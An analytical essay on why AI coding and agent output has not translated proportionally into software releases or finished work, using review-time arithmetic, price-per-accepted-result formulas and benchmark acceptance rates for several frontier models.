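If AI systems produce more work, companies should eventually sell or release more. Software is the best place to look, because programmers adopted AI early and their activity leaves records. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that the 802 developers they studied submitted 2.09 times as many pull requests with AI. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, normally reviewed before it is added to the product.

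MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found increases of up to 180% in coding activity but only 30% in releases, with no matching rise in downloads. If both increases applied to the same projects, each release would now involve about 2.2 times as much coding activity as before.

Suppose a developer works 40 hours a week, and each change takes three hours to write and one hour to review. The developer completes ten changes a week. With an AI agent, the developer spends only 0.3 hours describing each change and waiting for it, but reviewing the unfamiliar code takes 1.5 hours, and a third of the changes are unusable.

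| Case | Hours per change | Changes submitted | Changes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.0 | 10 | 10 |
| With AI | 1.8 | 22 | 15 |
| AI with no time spent on writing | 1.5 | 27 | 18 |
| AI with every change usable | 1.8 | 22 | 22 |

Submissions rise by 122%, but accepted changes rise by only 48%. An infinitely fast agent, even one that needed no instructions, would raise the number of accepted changes from 15 to 18. An agent that ran at the old speed but made no unusable changes would raise it to 22. Amdahl's law applies again here, because a faster agent does not shorten the time the reviewer needs for each change.

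After review, a software change may still have to wait for a scheduled release, a security check or a client's approval before it reaches customers. The company may also have no more good ideas for features than before. A simpler explanation for the lack of extra downloads could be that users have limited time for new software.

AI research may be an exception. METR studied how much AI is speeding up work at Anthropic and concluded that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times and says METR thinks AI's own research work probably caused most of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic has turned a large amount of machine output into faster progress.

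That evidence is hard for outsiders to assess. Anthropic redacted much of the report, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year, which would speed up research even if AI wrote none of the code. The measure of progress is Epoch AI's capabilities index, which is built from benchmarks and may therefore favour the checkable tasks on which models improve fastest.

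### The price of a finished task

AI companies sell tokens, but customers want finished work. The two prices are related by

price per accepted result = (price per token × tokens per attempt + cost of checking) ÷ share accepted

A lower token price reduces only one part of the total cost, and may not reduce the total at all if newer models generate more tokens, as the best models often do.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls fivefold to tenfold a year. At Epoch AI's rate of 49% a year for speed per dollar, better chips would explain only a factor of 1.5, leaving a factor of 3.4 to 6.7 for better software and lower profit margins.

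Fable 5.2, a frontier model, costs $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than Fable 5.1. But it generated 275 million tokens on the nine tests of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, almost four times as many as the median model. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports an average of $26.54 and 45 minutes per task.

That is about $35 an hour. The common estimate for one human brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which costs $0.49 an hour at the H100's price. The best available system therefore costs about 70 times as much per hour as the simplest brain-equivalent calculation suggests, and it still fails most of the freelance projects. That calculation is a poor guide to what a customer pays, but the gap does not show that the model uses 70 times as many operations, because the $35 covers electricity, servers, research and profit as well as chips.

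Tokens for OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, cost 20% less than GPT-6 Astra's, but OpenAI says the new model's cost per task on *Agents' Last Exam* is less than a third of the older model's. If the mix of input and output was the same, the new model used less than half as many tokens. OpenAI also estimates that it costs about 5% as much per task as Fable 5.2. OpenAI is comparing its own product with Fable at its most expensive setting, but a difference in chips is unlikely to explain a twentyfold gap between two leading models.

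The cost of failures and checking can exceed both. The Center for AI Safety limited most models to $50 of computing per project on the Remote Labor Index and gave Fable 5 $150 because its tokens cost more. Dividing each limit by the share of projects accepted gives the most that computing could have cost per accepted project. The table also assumes that a client spends one hour, worth $60, judging each submission.

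| Model | Share accepted | Computing per accepted project, at most | Judging per accepted project |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $800 | $960 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $600 | $720 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $950 | $380 |

Even if tokens were free, GPT-5.5 would cost $960 per accepted project, because the client would have to judge 16 submissions on average to find one good one. Fable 5 costs three times as much to run as Opus 4.8, but the two cost about the same once judging is included. At Fable 5.2's success rate of 41.3%, the judging cost would fall to about $145. These averages don't help a client whose project the agent can't do.

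### What faster chips would change

Some of the shortcomings in these trials involve speed. OpenAI reports that, in simulations of how long office tasks take on a computer, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Forty minutes is a long wait for someone who can't continue without the result. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that writes up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. At best, it would cut the average index task from 45 minutes to 18 and raise its price to $53. Faster chips with more memory bandwidth would make this kind of service cheaper and allow more agents to work at once.

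Faster computing would do little to fix the mistakes that made judges reject the work. In the Berkeley test, one run used $630 worth of computing and 763 million tokens and still succeeded only 2.9% of the time. The Center for AI Safety set its budgets so that agents would not reach the limit on too many projects, and many of the rejected submissions therefore came from agents that had stopped with budget left. A faster chip would not help an agent that stops because it judges its work finished. The Center's critic agent addresses this problem and uses more computing, but the gain depends on whether the critic can recognise bad work.

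Software made the clearest measurable difference on ARC-AGI-3, where the same model scored 37 percentage points higher on the same day with a different way of managing its context. Ho blames some of the problems with his article on the agent having too little context about how he likes to write. Two of the later failures at Epoch AI look more like poor judgement. Fable 5.1 made its cluttered chart despite having plenty of others to imitate, and GPT-6 Astra set the token limit that spoiled its own experiment. The gap between coding activity and releases depends on how companies review, test and sell software.

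Faster chips can still help with all of these indirectly, because they make larger training runs affordable, and larger runs have produced more capable models. But this effect is far too irregular to convert FLOP/s into workers. In the year to mid-2026, the total 8-bit computing speed of the world's AI chips grew 2.6-fold. At METR's latest rate, the time horizon grows tenfold in a year, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. The agents that Epoch AI tried on its own staff's work failed every task in February 2026, and by October they did one basic charting job well enough to keep.
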